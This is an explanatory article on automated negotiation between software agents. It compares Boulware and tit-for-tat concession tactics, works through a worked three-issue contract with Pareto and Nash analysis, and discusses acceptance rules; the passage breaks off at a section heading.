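# Boulware and tit-for-tat concession in automated negotiation, and what learning the opponent's preferences changes

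## The negotiation setting and the example contract

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which computer programs, usually called agents, make offers on behalf of people, firms or other programs. Researchers have worked on it since the early 1980s. Baarslag (2014), in *What to Bid and When to Stop*, lists uses including e-commerce, controlling the load on an electrical grid, finding parking spaces and letting Mars rovers decide which of them is better equipped for a task. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, modelled an early industrial case, British Telecom's process for quoting a customer the cost of a network. One step was a credit check, which the customer-service agent had to hire another agent to do. The two agents bargained over price, quality, completion time and the penalty for breach.

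An agent in that position will rarely get a deal unless it concedes at some point. Two rules for conceding have become standard. An agent using a Boulware tactic holds out until near the deadline and then concedes quickly, while one using a tit-for-tat tactic answers the other side's concessions with its own. Understanding what either rule does, and what it leaves undone, requires knowing the setting in which the agents meet.

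### Taking turns against a clock

Two agents negotiate over a fixed list of issues, such as price and delivery date. In most research, they follow the alternating-offers protocol. One agent proposes a complete deal, with a value for every issue. The other accepts it, ends the talks, or replies with a complete deal of its own. They take turns responding this way until one of them ends the negotiation by accepting or walking away, or time runs out. The whole exchange is called a session.

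Other protocols include monotonic concession, which requires each agent to make every offer worse for itself than its last one, and protocols that let agents argue as well as propose. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) contrasts these argument-based systems with proposal-based ones, in which an agent can only propose, accept or leave. Alternating offers is proposal-based, so a supplier cannot say "long warranties are expensive for us", and the buyer can learn this during the session only from the offers the supplier makes and the ones it turns down.

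The deadline may be a number of rounds or a stretch of real time, and the agents may share it or each have a private one. Baarslag uses a shared real-time deadline, so nobody knows in advance how many offers will fit, because an agent that computes for longer leaves time for fewer of them. In some scenarios, a deal also loses value as time passes. Its utility is multiplied by δ^t, where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline and δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.5, a deal worth 0.75 at the start is worth about 0.53 halfway through.

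The negotiation has a deadline because without some time pressure neither agent has a reason to accept anything. Baarslag points out that an agent with unlimited time could try a huge number of proposals to learn what the other side likes. Under a deadline, an agent that refuses to concede or keeps testing proposals risks running out of time before reaching an agreement.

### A contract with three issues

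In the example contract, a buyer and a supplier must agree on price, delivery and warranty. Each issue has three possible values, so there are 27 possible deals. The scores p (price), d (delivery) and w (warranty) are each 1 for the buyer's favourite value, 0.5 for the middle value and 0 for the worst.

| Issue | Score 1 | Score 0.5 | Score 0 | Weight for buyer | Weight for supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
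| Price (p) | low | medium | high | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Delivery (d) | fast | medium | slow | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Warranty (w) | long | medium | short | 0.1 | 0.5 |

An agent's utility is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good a deal is for its side. The usual way to compute it is a weighted sum: score each issue separately, multiply by the importance of that issue, and add up, with the weights summing to 1. Here that gives

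buyer's utility = 0.6p + 0.3d + 0.1w

supplier's utility = 1 − (0.2p + 0.3d + 0.5w)

The supplier's formula subtracts from 1 because its interests are opposed to the buyer's on every issue, so whatever scores 1 for the buyer scores 0 for the supplier. For example, low price, medium delivery and short warranty score 1, 0.5 and 0 for the buyer. The buyer gets 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, and the supplier gets 1 − (0.2 + 0.15) = 0.65.

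Additive utility is a simplification. Each issue contributes the same amount whatever happens on the others, so the function cannot represent a long warranty mattering more when the supplier has rushed the job. Non-linear utility functions can capture such links but require more computation. The additive form is nevertheless common in the research, and it makes the example easy to check by hand. The example is also small enough to list all twenty-seven deals, which is infeasible in a large domain. De Jonge (2025) added a separate chapter on large domains to an introductory textbook on automated negotiation in November 2026.

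Both agents know the 27 deals, but neither knows the other's utility function. In Baarslag's setting, an agent doesn't even know how the opponent ranks the issues, and it has no probability distribution to start from. A buyer can safely guess that the supplier would like a higher price, but doesn't know that price carries only a fifth of the supplier's weight and warranty carries half.

Negotiators deliberately hide their preferences because the other side can use them, and Faratin, Sierra and Jennings treat this as a basic fact about agents that work for different organisations. The decision analyst Howard Raiffa, whose additive model they adapted, had shown how to compute an efficient deal when both sides disclose their scoring functions. In a competitive negotiation they don't, and as Faratin and colleagues put it, "it is not possible to optimize an unknown function".

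Each side also has a reservation value, which is the utility it gets with no deal and so the lowest it should accept. For a buyer who would otherwise accept a rival supplier's quote, it is the utility of that quote. In the example contract both reservation values are 0, so any deal is at least as good as none. In practice, agents often lack this guarantee and may begin without knowing whether any deal meets both reservation values.

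### The frontier and the Nash bargaining solution

Some of the 27 deals are worse for both sides than another available deal. A contract with medium price, medium delivery and short warranty gives the buyer 0.45 and the supplier 0.75, while one with low price, slow delivery and short warranty gives them 0.6 and 0.8. The agents might still sign the first contract because neither can see both sides' values.

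A deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal makes one side better off without making the other worse off. These deals together form the Pareto frontier, and the example contract has seven of them:

| Price | Delivery | Warranty | Buyer | Supplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | fast | long | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| low | fast | medium | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.2375 |
| low | fast | short | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
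| low | medium | short | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.4875 |
| low | slow | short | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| medium | slow | short | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| high | slow | short | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The table lists the issues, from top to bottom, in the order a well-informed buyer would concede them. Warranty comes first because the buyer loses only 0.05 per step while the supplier gains 0.25. Delivery is next, with the buyer losing 0.15 per step and the supplier gaining the same amount. Price is last because the buyer loses 0.3 per step and the supplier gains only 0.1.

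The frontier excludes wasteful deals but leaves more than one to choose from. The buyer would prefer the top row and the supplier the bottom one. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash derived a single solution from a few general assumptions about what a reasonable bargain looks like. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains over their reservation values. With both reservation values at 0, the gains equal the utilities, and the solution is low price, medium delivery and short warranty, at (0.75, 0.65), with a product of 0.4875. Slow delivery instead of medium would give a slightly lower product, 0.48.

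Reservation values can change which deal has the highest product of the two sides' gains. Suppose the buyer has a rival quote worth 0.4. Its gain from the (0.75, 0.65) deal falls to 0.35, and the product falls to about 0.23. Low price, fast delivery and short warranty now does better, with a gain of 0.5 for each side and a product of 0.25, so the buyer gets faster delivery because it has the rival quote.

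The Nash solution is used here to evaluate deals after they are made. An experimenter who knows both utility functions can measure how far a deal landed from the Nash solution or from the frontier, but an agent can't aim at (0.75, 0.65) when it knows only the first number. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (2002), in *Using similarity criteria to make issue trade-offs in automated negotiations*, object that theories of this type specify the properties of the outcome but not the process of reaching it. The most common measure is simpler and takes the average utility an agent earns over many sessions. Vente and colleagues caution that this average is meaningful only relative to a given utility function, because if the function is multiplied by ten, the same agent making the same decisions appears ten times as good. Keeping all utilities between 0 and 1 removes the crudest version of that problem.

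### Why splitting every issue down the middle wastes value

Two people who know nothing about each other's priorities might well settle on medium price, medium delivery and medium warranty, which looks fair. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings note in their 2002 paper that the midpoint on each issue often becomes a focal point, from which the negotiators then look for a deal that is better for both.

In the example contract, both sides can do better than the all-medium deal, which gives each a utility of 0.5. Lowering the price from medium to low raises the buyer's utility by 0.3 and reduces the supplier's by 0.1. Cutting the warranty from medium to short reduces the buyer's utility by 0.05 and raises the supplier's by 0.25. Together, these changes produce the Nash bargaining solution, with 0.75 for the buyer and 0.65 for the supplier, so both sides prefer it to the all-medium deal out of self-interest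 alone.

The waste comes from the difference in weights. The buyer cares six times as much about price as about warranty, and the supplier cares two and a half times as much about warranty as about price. Meeting in the middle on both issues gives each side half of something it wants badly and half of something it barely wants. (Had the weights been identical, every deal would have added up to exactly 1 across the two sides, and the all-medium deal would have been as efficient as any other. The same holds when price is the only issue.)

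The all-medium deal is also one of three that the supplier values at exactly 0.5. The second combines low price, fast delivery and a short warranty, and the third combines high price, slow delivery and a long warranty. The supplier has no reason of its own to prefer any of the three, but the buyer values them at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, respectively.

### Three decisions at every turn

When an offer arrives, an agent has to decide how much to demand for itself, which offer at that level to send, and whether to accept the offer it received. Baarslag built an agent architecture with a separate component for each decision and showed that most existing agents fit it.

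An agent's target utility is how much it demands, and in practice it is often a narrow range. Boulware and tit-for-tat tactics are rules for lowering this target, Boulware as time passes and tit-for-tat in response to the opponent's moves. Suppose the buyer's rule currently sets the target between 0.7 and 0.8. Four of the 27 deals give the buyer a utility in that range.

| Price | Delivery | Warranty | Buyer | Supplier |
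|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | medium | medium | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| low | medium | short | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| low | slow | long | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| medium | fast | long | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The buyer can calculate its own column but has to guess the supplier's. An agent with a preference model, a running estimate of the opponent's utility function, sends whichever of the four deals the model rates best for the supplier. An agent without a preference model might pick a deal at random or choose the one it prefers.

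In Baarslag's design, the agent decides whether to accept an offer last, after preparing its own next offer, so that it can compare the two. If the supplier's proposal is worth 0.8 to the buyer and the buyer's next offer would be worth 0.75 to it, the buyer should accept the proposal.

The four deals are worth about the same to the buyer, so its choice among them matters mainly because it affects whether the supplier accepts. Suppose the supplier would currently accept any deal worth at least 0.6 to itself. Of the four, only the deal with a low price, medium delivery and a short warranty meets that threshold. If the buyer proposes it, the supplier accepts and the buyer gets 0.75. If the buyer proposes one of the other three, the supplier refuses. If the buyer's tactic then lowers its target, it may end up with 0.6, even though the supplier would have accepted a deal worth 0.75 to the buyer.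 Faratin, Sierra and Jennings made a similar criticism of their own earlier agents, which could concede on each issue separately but could not trade one issue against another while keeping the deal's value to themselves constant.

Baarslag notes, though, that an agent may predict its opponent's preferences very well and still do badly because it concedes far too quickly.

"Concession" can mean lowering one's own target utility or making an offer that gives the other side more. A large concession in one sense can be small in the other, because the two sides value the terms differently. If a buyer opens with its ideal deal and then raises the price from low to medium, it gives up 0.3 in utility and the supplier gains 0.1. If it instead cuts the warranty from long to short, it gives up 0.1 and the supplier gains 0.5.

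Boulware and tit-for-tat both determine how much an agent concedes, and learning the opponent's preferences helps it choose which deal to offer at that level of concession. How much this learning improves the agent's final deals may depend on the opponent. Early on, a well-chosen offer has less chance of working against an opponent that holds out until the last moment, whatever it is offered, than against one that responds to each move.

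## Building a Boulware agent

A Boulware agent bases its demands only on how much time has passed. It considers the other side's proposals only when deciding whether to accept one. This makes the agent easy to program, but the programmer has to choose several numbers in advance without knowing the opponent.

### The concession curve

The standard procedure comes from Faratin and colleagues, who defined a family of time-dependent tactics in 1998. Their agent treats each issue separately and needs a range of acceptable values for it. Suppose a buyer will pay anything from 100 to 200 for a service. At time t it offers a price of

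100 + α(t) × (200 − 100)

where α(t) is the share of the range that the buyer has conceded so far. A seller applies the same rule from the top of its range downwards. The function α starts at a constant κ, stays between 0 and 1, and reaches 1 at the deadline T, when the buyer offers 200, the worst price it can accept. With κ at 0.1, the buyer opens at 110.

Two kinds of curve meet these conditions:

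polynomial: α(t) = κ + (1 − κ)(t/T)^(1/β)

exponential: α(t) = e^((1 − t/T)^β · ln κ)

In both, β is the concession exponent. A value below 1 gives a Boulware tactic, and a value above 1 gives a Conceder tactic, which makes most of its concessions early. For κ = 0.1, the buyer's price changes as follows.

| Share of time gone | Polynomial, β = 0.2 | Exponential, β = 0.2 | Polynomial, β = 5 | Exponential, β = 5 |
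|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 110 | 110 | 167 | 126 |
| 0.5 | 113 | 113 | 188 | 193 |
| 0.9 | 163 | 123 | 198 | 200 |
| 0.99 | 196 | 140 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

At small β, the exponential buyer concedes much later than the polynomial buyer. It is still offering 140 with 1% of the time left and has to concede the remaining 60 almost at once. At large β, the polynomial buyer concedes two thirds of its range in the first tenth of the session, and the exponential buyer catches up by the halfway point. The exponential curve requires κ above 0 because ln 0 is undefined, so an agent that opens with its ideal deal (κ = 0) has to use the polynomial.

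### From prices to a target utility

Many later agents apply the curve to the value of the whole deal. An agent that opens with its best deal (κ = 0) and has a reservation value r gets the target utility

target = 1 − (1 − r)(t/T)^(1/β)

With one target for the whole deal, the buyer in the example contract can give up the warranty first and keep the low price, instead of conceding on every issue at the same pace.

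Suppose the buyer has a rival quote worth 0.3, so that r = 0.3. Its targets are then:

| Share of time gone | β = 0.2 (Boulware) | β = 1 (linear) | β = 2 (Conceder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Boulware buyer repeats its ideal contract until 59% of the time has passed, when its target utility falls to 0.95, the value of its second-best contract. Its target does not reach 0.75, the buyer's utility at the Nash bargaining solution, until 81%. The linear buyer's target reaches 0.75 at 36% and the Conceder's at 13%.

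Sources use different letters for this parameter. Faratin and colleagues use β, TU Delft source code for a negotiating agent uses e, and *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses c. The letter e is easily confused with the constant in the exponential curve. The exponent can cause a worse mistake, because it is 1/β in the polynomial curve and β in the exponential. A programmer who puts β where 1/β belongs turns the β = 0.2 agent into a Conceder that demands only 0.39 halfway to the deadline.

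### Hardliners and General Electric

As β shrinks towards 0, the agent concedes nothing until the deadline, then concedes everything. *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (2016) lists this as a separate strategy, sit-and-wait, and suggests that it suits an agent with a monopoly. A hardliner doesn't concede even at the deadline. The TU Delft code produces one by treating β = 0 as a special case, which also avoids a division by zero. As β grows without limit, the agent drops to its reservation value immediately after its opening offer.

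The Boulware strategy is named after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric vice president who changed how the company bargained with its unions after a crippling strike in 1946. In *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company*, appeals court judge Kaufman (1969) described the method. The company asked its local managers what the workers wanted, worked out the cost of a package, and presented it as a "fair, firm offer" with a huge publicity campaign. It would change the offer if the union pointed to facts it had overlooked, but not merely because the union disagreed.

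In the 1960 talks, a union negotiator proposed moving some of the money for raises into unemployment benefits, at no extra cost to the company. General Electric's chief negotiator refused, saying "we would look ridiculous to change it at this late date". The union went on strike in early October and gave in three weeks later. *Boulwareism and Good Faith Collective Bargaining*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, acknowledged that the method seemed able to reach the same results as ordinary haggling more efficiently, but the National Labor Relations Board found that the method violated the duty to bargain in good faith.

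Howard Raiffa adopted the name in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982), and it passed from there into software with a different meaning. General Electric opened close to where it intended to finish, whereas a Boulware agent opens by demanding everything and, if the opponent never accepts, ends at its reservation value. Boulware himself derided that kind of bargaining. In a 1989 Forbes interview, which Weber reprinted for a business school class in *DECS 452 Week 6*, he called it "amateur theatricals" when employers offered nothing at first and then, under a strike threat, gave the raise they had thought right all along.

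Neither version is quite a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Boulware told Forbes that unions had accepted only one of his initial offers without amendment in 14 years. Faratin and colleagues bring the agent closer to a single offer in a footnote, where they presume that its range of values is small, so that its last offer differs little from its first. That presumption doesn't hold for an agent whose target falls from 1 to 0.3.

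### Choosing β and the opening demand

A small β helps the agent avoid giving away value that the opponent would have conceded anyway, but it also leaves less time for a deal. If buyer and supplier both use r = 0.3 and β = 0.2, none of the 27 contracts meets both targets until 87% of the session has passed. The wait falls to half the session with β = 1 and a quarter with β = 2.

An agent loses nothing by waiting if a deal keeps its value. But with a discount factor of 0.5, a contract keeps 71% of its value if the linear pair signs it halfway through the negotiation, and only 55% if the Boulware pair signs it 87% of the way through. A discount therefore favours a larger β, although the best choice also depends on how the opponent concedes.

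An agent can use more than one β in a negotiation. Faratin and colleagues let it compute its offer as a weighted average of several tactics and change the weights over time, for example from Boulware to Conceder as the deadline approaches. The programmer then also has to choose how the weights change, and a late shift can still leave the opponent too little time to respond.

The opening demand depends on κ. With r = 0.3, raising κ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the first target from 1 to 0.93. Opening at 1 concedes nothing, and a supplier might accept. Weber advises human negotiators to open as toughly as they can without being ridiculous, since an excessive demand antagonises people and a generous one looks weak. Neither risk applies against a program that follows only the clock, where the drawback of a high opening is the time spent on offers the supplier would never accept. Faratin and colleagues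 leave the choice of κ to experience.

### Setting the reservation value

The reservation value sets the end of the curve and so affects every target before it. With 90% of the time gone, a β = 0.2 buyer with a rival quote worth 0.3 demands 0.59, while one with no alternative (r = 0) demands 0.41. The second buyer concedes more even though the supplier can't see that it has no alternative.

Weber's classroom data suggest that this softness may be unnecessary. In a bargaining role-play called Salty Dog, some sellers had an alternative worth $1,900 and others one worth $2,900. Buyers also had either a strong or a weak position. Between 1987 and 2016, over 97% of pairs agreed in every combination, and the strong sellers got about $170 to $250 more on average. Weber argues that if nearly everyone reaches a deal, weak parties should bargain as if they were strong. The argument holds only while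 agreement is nearly certain, and in this exercise a deal was always possible. A weak Boulware agent would act strong by setting r above its true reservation value. A buyer that sets r to 0.7 when its alternative is worth 0.3 will miss a contract worth 0.6 if that is the best the supplier will accept.

The reservation value can also change during a session. If the buyer's rival quote improves from 0.3 to 0.6 when 90% of the time has passed, its target jumps from 0.59 to 0.76. Under the formula, the buyer then withdraws a contract worth 0.6 that it may have just proposed. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) warns that in freight brokerage the other side takes such retractions as bad faith. It also cites an earlier method, PredictRV, which predicts changes in the reservation value and smooths the offers but doesn't guarantee that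 they never move backwards.

### Calculating the concessions instead

The β curve is a rule of thumb, but an agent that has estimates of which deals the opponent would accept can calculate its offers instead. *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains* (Baarslag, Gerding, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2015) shows how to find the sequence of offers with the highest expected payoff. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) extends the approach to an agent with a private reservation value.

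In one example, Bo is choosing a restaurant to propose to a friend, Ace, and has time for only one proposal. If Ace refuses, Bo eats a meal from the freezer.

| Proposal | Bo's utility | Chance Ace accepts | Expected utility, freezer meal worth 0 | Expected utility, freezer meal worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Sushi | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Fast food | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

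When the freezer meal is worth nothing, Bo should propose fast food. When it is worth 0.2, Bo should propose sushi, because Bo now loses less if Ace refuses, and Ace is most likely to refuse sushi.

With two proposals, Bo's expected utility is u₁a₁ + (1 − a₁)[u₂a₂ + (1 − a₂)r], where u is Bo's utility for a proposal, a is the chance that Ace accepts it, and r is the value of the freezer meal. Bo still opens with sushi whether r is 0 or 0.2. The second proposal should be fast food if r is 0 and Italian if r is 0.2, so Bo concedes less when the fallback is better.

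For longer sequences, MIA-RVelous, an algorithm by Florijn and colleagues, builds a list by repeatedly adding the deal that most increases the expected utility of the whole list. It sorts the list from the agent's best deal to its worst, so the agent concedes as it moves down the list. The running time grows with the number of rounds and the square of the number of deals. For the example contract and ten rounds, the algorithm takes thousands of steps, while checking every sequence would take about 200 trillion.

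The sequence is optimal only if the acceptance probabilities are correct and stay fixed during the session. A supplier on a Boulware curve breaks the second condition, because it will refuse a contract halfway through the session and accept the same contract once 90% of the time has passed. A plain β curve does not use acceptance probabilities, which is a reason to choose one against an unfamiliar opponent.

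### When to accept

The usual rule is to accept any offer worth at least as much as the agent's own next offer. This needs no extra parameter, and the agent accepts lower offers as its target falls. When 90% of the time has passed, the Boulware buyer has a target of 0.59 and its next offer is a contract worth 0.6, so it accepts anything worth 0.6 or more. The rule should accept ties, as it does in *Studying the impact of negotiation environments on negotiation teams' performance* (2016). Otherwise, a buyer could reject a contract and then propose the same one.

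In *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation*, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013) tested this rule against others. They combined the bidding method of each of three leading entrants in the 2010 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition with 102 acceptance rules. The opponents used the bidding methods of all seven entrants. Each session lasted three minutes and scored 0 if it ended without a deal. The four scenarios had from 27 to 1,600 possible deals.

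| The agent accepts an offer if | Average utility | Sessions with a deal | Average utility of deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is worth at least 0.9 | 0.343 | 36% | 0.952 |
| it is worth at least 0.55 | 0.619 | 92% | 0.671 |
| 95% of the time has gone | 0.648 | 100% | 0.648 |
| it at least matches the agent's next offer | 0.683 | 81% | 0.843 |
| it comes close to the agent's next offer | 0.737 | 89% | 0.830 |
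| it matches the next offer or, after 98% of the time, is the best recent offer | 0.762 | 100% | 0.764 |

The average utility is the share of sessions that end in a deal multiplied by the average value of those deals. An agent that accepts only offers worth at least 0.9 gets excellent deals, but too rarely. If it instead accepts any offer once 95% of the time has passed, it always gets a deal, but often a poor one. Another rule accepts offers that come close in value to the agent's own next offer. It multiplies the received offer's value by 1.02 and adds 0.04 before comparing it with the value of that next offer.

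The best of these rules compares the current offer with the opponent's offers over a past period as long as the time remaining. With two seconds left, the agent accepts an offer at least as good as everything the opponent proposed in the previous two seconds, on the assumption that nothing better is likely to come. A builder should also set the reservation value as a minimum, which these tests didn't require because any deal in them was at least as good as none.

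The plain next-offer rule did worse because it relies on the bidding method to concede in time. A β curve that reaches r at the deadline does concede in time, so it may gain less from the combined rule than the competition entrants did. In the experiment, the opponents could not accept offers, so every agreement depended on the agent under test accepting. This probably lowered the agreement rates of the stricter rules. None of the scenarios had a discount factor, so waiting until 98% of the time had passed did not reduce the value of an agreement.

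### Rounds, seconds and missed deals

An agent with a deadline measured in rounds can count exactly how many offers it has left, but a steep concession curve can make it skip good deals. In a ten-round session, the β = 0.2 buyer's target falls from 0.77 in round 8 to 0.59 in round 9 and 0.30 in round 10. If it always sends the contract just above its target, it proposes contracts worth 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to itself in those rounds. It never proposes the Nash bargaining solution, worth 0.75 to it, even if the supplier would have accepted it. If the buyer can instead send any contract that meets its target, it can propose the Nash solution in round 9.

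A real-time deadline usually lets the agent make more offers and concede in smaller steps, but the agent can't be sure that its last offer will arrive in time. Suppose a buyer with r = 0.3 uses β = 0.02 in a three-minute session. One second before the end, it still demands 0.47. If its next turn comes too late, it loses every deal worth between 0.3 and 0.47, all of which are at least as good as its alternative. With β = 0.2, its target at the same moment is 0.32. A programmer can reduce the risk by setting T in the formula a few seconds before the real deadline, though the agent then concedes slightly earlier.

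Private deadlines cause the same problem on a larger scale. If the β = 0.2 buyer plans for ten minutes and the supplier leaves after eight, the buyer has come down only to 0.77. Faratin and colleagues proposed letting the agent change its deadline T during the session. Their agent sets a later deadline when it is negotiating with more counterparts, since it depends less on any one of them, and an earlier one as the exchanges grow longer. These changes reflect the agent's own need for a deal and don't predict when a particular supplier will leave.

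*ChargingBoul* (2025) describes an agent that makes a concession near the end of the negotiation. It estimates the opponent's concession curve and waits until it believes the opponent is within about 15% of the lowest utility it would accept. For an opponent on a β = 0.2 curve, this happens after roughly 97% of the negotiation time has passed. Against Boulware-like opponents, the agent then lowers its own utility floor from 0.5 to 0.3. It proposes the best offer it has received back to the opponent if that offer is worth more than the new floor and the agent predicts that it isn't too generous to the opponent.

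It makes no such concession to a hardliner, on the grounds that a failed session hurts the hardliner's tournament score more than its own. That reasoning applies only when agents compete for rank. A buyer with r = 0.3 that refuses a contract worth 0.4 from a hardline supplier loses 0.1, however much the supplier loses.

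## Building a tit-for-tat agent

A tit-for-tat agent bases its demands on what its opponent has just done. The name comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. A player always scores more in a round by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a tournament of programs that played this game. Henderson, Crouch and colleagues recount that the winner was a very simple program that cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. In *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations*, Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013) attribute the strategy's robustness to never defecting first, retaliating when provoked, and forgiving after retaliating once.

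Negotiation differs from Axelrod's iterated prisoner's dilemma in three ways that affect the agent's design. A supplier can cut its price by 1 or by 50, so the buyer has to decide whether to concede in return and by how much. In Axelrod's game, players score points every round, so retaliation hurts a defector immediately. Negotiators gain nothing until they sign, and unless payoffs are discounted over time, an agent that stops conceding loses nothing until the deadline is close. Players in Axelrod's game can also see whether the other cooperated, while a buyer sees the supplier's new offer but not what the supplier gave up to make it.

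### Three formulas for a price

Faratin and colleagues call tactics of this kind behaviour-dependent. They suggest them for agents under little pressure to reach a deal, as a protection against exploitation. They give three formulas, each for a single numerical issue. If b(n) is the opponent's latest offer and b(n − 1) the one before it, the formulas are:

relative: next offer = own last offer × b(n − δ) / b(n − δ + 1)

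random absolute: next offer = own last offer + b(n − δ) − b(n − δ + 1) ± R

averaged: next offer = own last offer × b(n − γ) / b(n)

The lag δ determines which of the opponent's moves the agent copies. With δ = 1 it copies the latest move, and with δ = 2 the move before that. Faratin and colleagues include R, a random whole number between 0 and a limit M, to help the agents escape local minima. The averaged formula compares the opponent's offers over a window of γ moves, and with γ = 1 it is identical to the relative formula with δ = 1. If a result falls outside the agent's acceptable range, the agent offers the nearest end of the range.

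The formulas work only once the opponent has made enough offers to compare. Until then, the agents in Faratin and colleagues' experiments opened at the price set by κ and conceded along a polynomial time-dependent curve.

*Evaluations of Tactics for Automated Negotiations* (Lee and Chang, 2008) works through a short price negotiation that exposes a flaw in two of the formulas. A seller with a range of 150 to 300 faces a buyer who opens at 100 and adds 10 every round. The seller makes the first offer in each round and lowers its price by 10 until its formula applies. The table gives the paper's runs for the relative and averaged formulas, and adds a run of the absolute formula with R set to 0.

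| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 | 180 |
| Seller, relative (δ = 1) | 300 | 290 | 264 | 242 | 223 | 207 | 193 | 181 | 171 |
| Seller, averaged (γ = 3) | 300 | 290 | 280 | 270 | 208 | 163 | 150 | | |
| Seller, absolute (δ = 1) | 300 | 290 | 280 | 270 | 260 | 250 | 240 | 230 | 220 |

The relative seller's price falls to 171 in round 9, and the buyer, who was about to offer 180, accepts. The absolute seller matches the buyer step for step, and in round 11 they agree on 200, exactly halfway between their opening offers.

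The relative seller does worse because it matches percentages. When the buyer goes from 100 to 110, the seller multiplies its price by 100/110, lowering it by 26 in return for an increase of 10. Lee and Chang show that the intermediate offers cancel out, so the seller's price in any round is 290 × 100 divided by the buyer's previous offer. The product of the two prices stays at 29,000, and they meet near its square root, 170. The absolute formula keeps the sum constant, so the prices meet at the average of the two opening prices.

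A buyer who uses the relative formula benefits from the same bias, which again pulls the deal below the midpoint. Faratin and colleagues came across this effect unexpectedly, in simulations where buyers earned more than sellers. When they replaced the behaviour-dependent tactics with time-dependent ones, the gap shrank, and most of what remained came from always letting the buyer go first. The size of the bias also depends on where the price scale starts. If a fixed fee of 1,000 were added to every price, the same move by the buyer would cost the seller about 12 instead of 26.

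The averaged formula does still worse. Despite its name, it measures the opponent's total movement over the window rather than the average per step, because it divides the offer from γ moves ago by the latest one. In round 5 the buyer has gone from 100 to 130 over three moves, and the seller responds to all three at once, falling from 270 to 208. In the next round it responds to two of those moves again. Lee and Chang's seller would end at 130, but clipping to its range of 150 to 300 stops it at 150. Taking the cube root of the ratio would give a true average, and the seller's price in round 5 would be 247.

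The absolute formula is therefore the sensible default for a single price, but it still rewards an exaggerated opening. If the buyer had opened at 50 and made the same steps of 10, the two sides would have met at about 175.

### Whose utility to measure in

With several issues, an agent could apply a formula to each one separately. Lee and Chang instead apply it to the utility of the whole proposal, which leaves the agent free to trade one issue against another. For the absolute formula with δ = 1 and no random term, the rule becomes

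next target = own last target − (value of the opponent's latest offer − value of its previous offer)

where both values are utilities to the agent itself. The relative formula is dangerous in this form. In the example contract, the supplier's ideal deal is worth 0 to the buyer, so if the supplier opens with it and then offers anything better, the ratio is 0 and the buyer's target drops straight to its reservation value.

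Even the absolute rule measures the opponent's concession in the wrong currency. Suppose the supplier opens with high price, slow delivery and short warranty, then improves the warranty to medium. It gives up 0.25, but the buyer gains only 0.05 and lowers its own target by only 0.05. If both agents follow the rule and each keeps conceding on warranty, the session goes like this:

| Turn | Offer | Buyer | Supplier |
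|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | high, slow, short | 0 | 1 |
| Buyer | low, fast, long | 1 | 0 |
| Supplier | high, slow, medium | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Buyer | low, fast, medium | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Supplier | high, slow, long | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Buyer | low, fast, short | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The supplier accepts the last offer because its own next offer would be worth only 0.25 to it. Apart from the supplier's opening move, each agent has given back exactly as much as it received, yet the supplier has conceded 0.5 and the buyer 0.1.

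The error can also go the other way. For the same sacrifice of 0.25, the supplier could have offered medium price, medium delivery and short warranty, which is worth 0.45 to the buyer. The buyer would then have lowered its target to 0.55.

Baarslag and colleagues describe four ways for an agent to match an opponent's concession. The agent can measure that concession by the utility the opponent loses or the utility the agent gains, and it can measure its own concession in return by either party's utility. They use the agent's own utility for both, because that is the only utility function the agent knows. The other three ways depend on a model of the opponent's preferences, which may be wrong.

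Measuring the opponent's concessions by what the agent gains also gives the opponent a reason to look for offers that help the agent. An agent that instead measures them by what the opponent gives up will reward a large sacrifice even when it gains nothing from it. But the incentive works only if the opponent can discover which offers help. A supplier with no model of the buyer's preferences may keep improving the warranty, get almost nothing back and conclude that the buyer is stubborn.

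### Matching without a model

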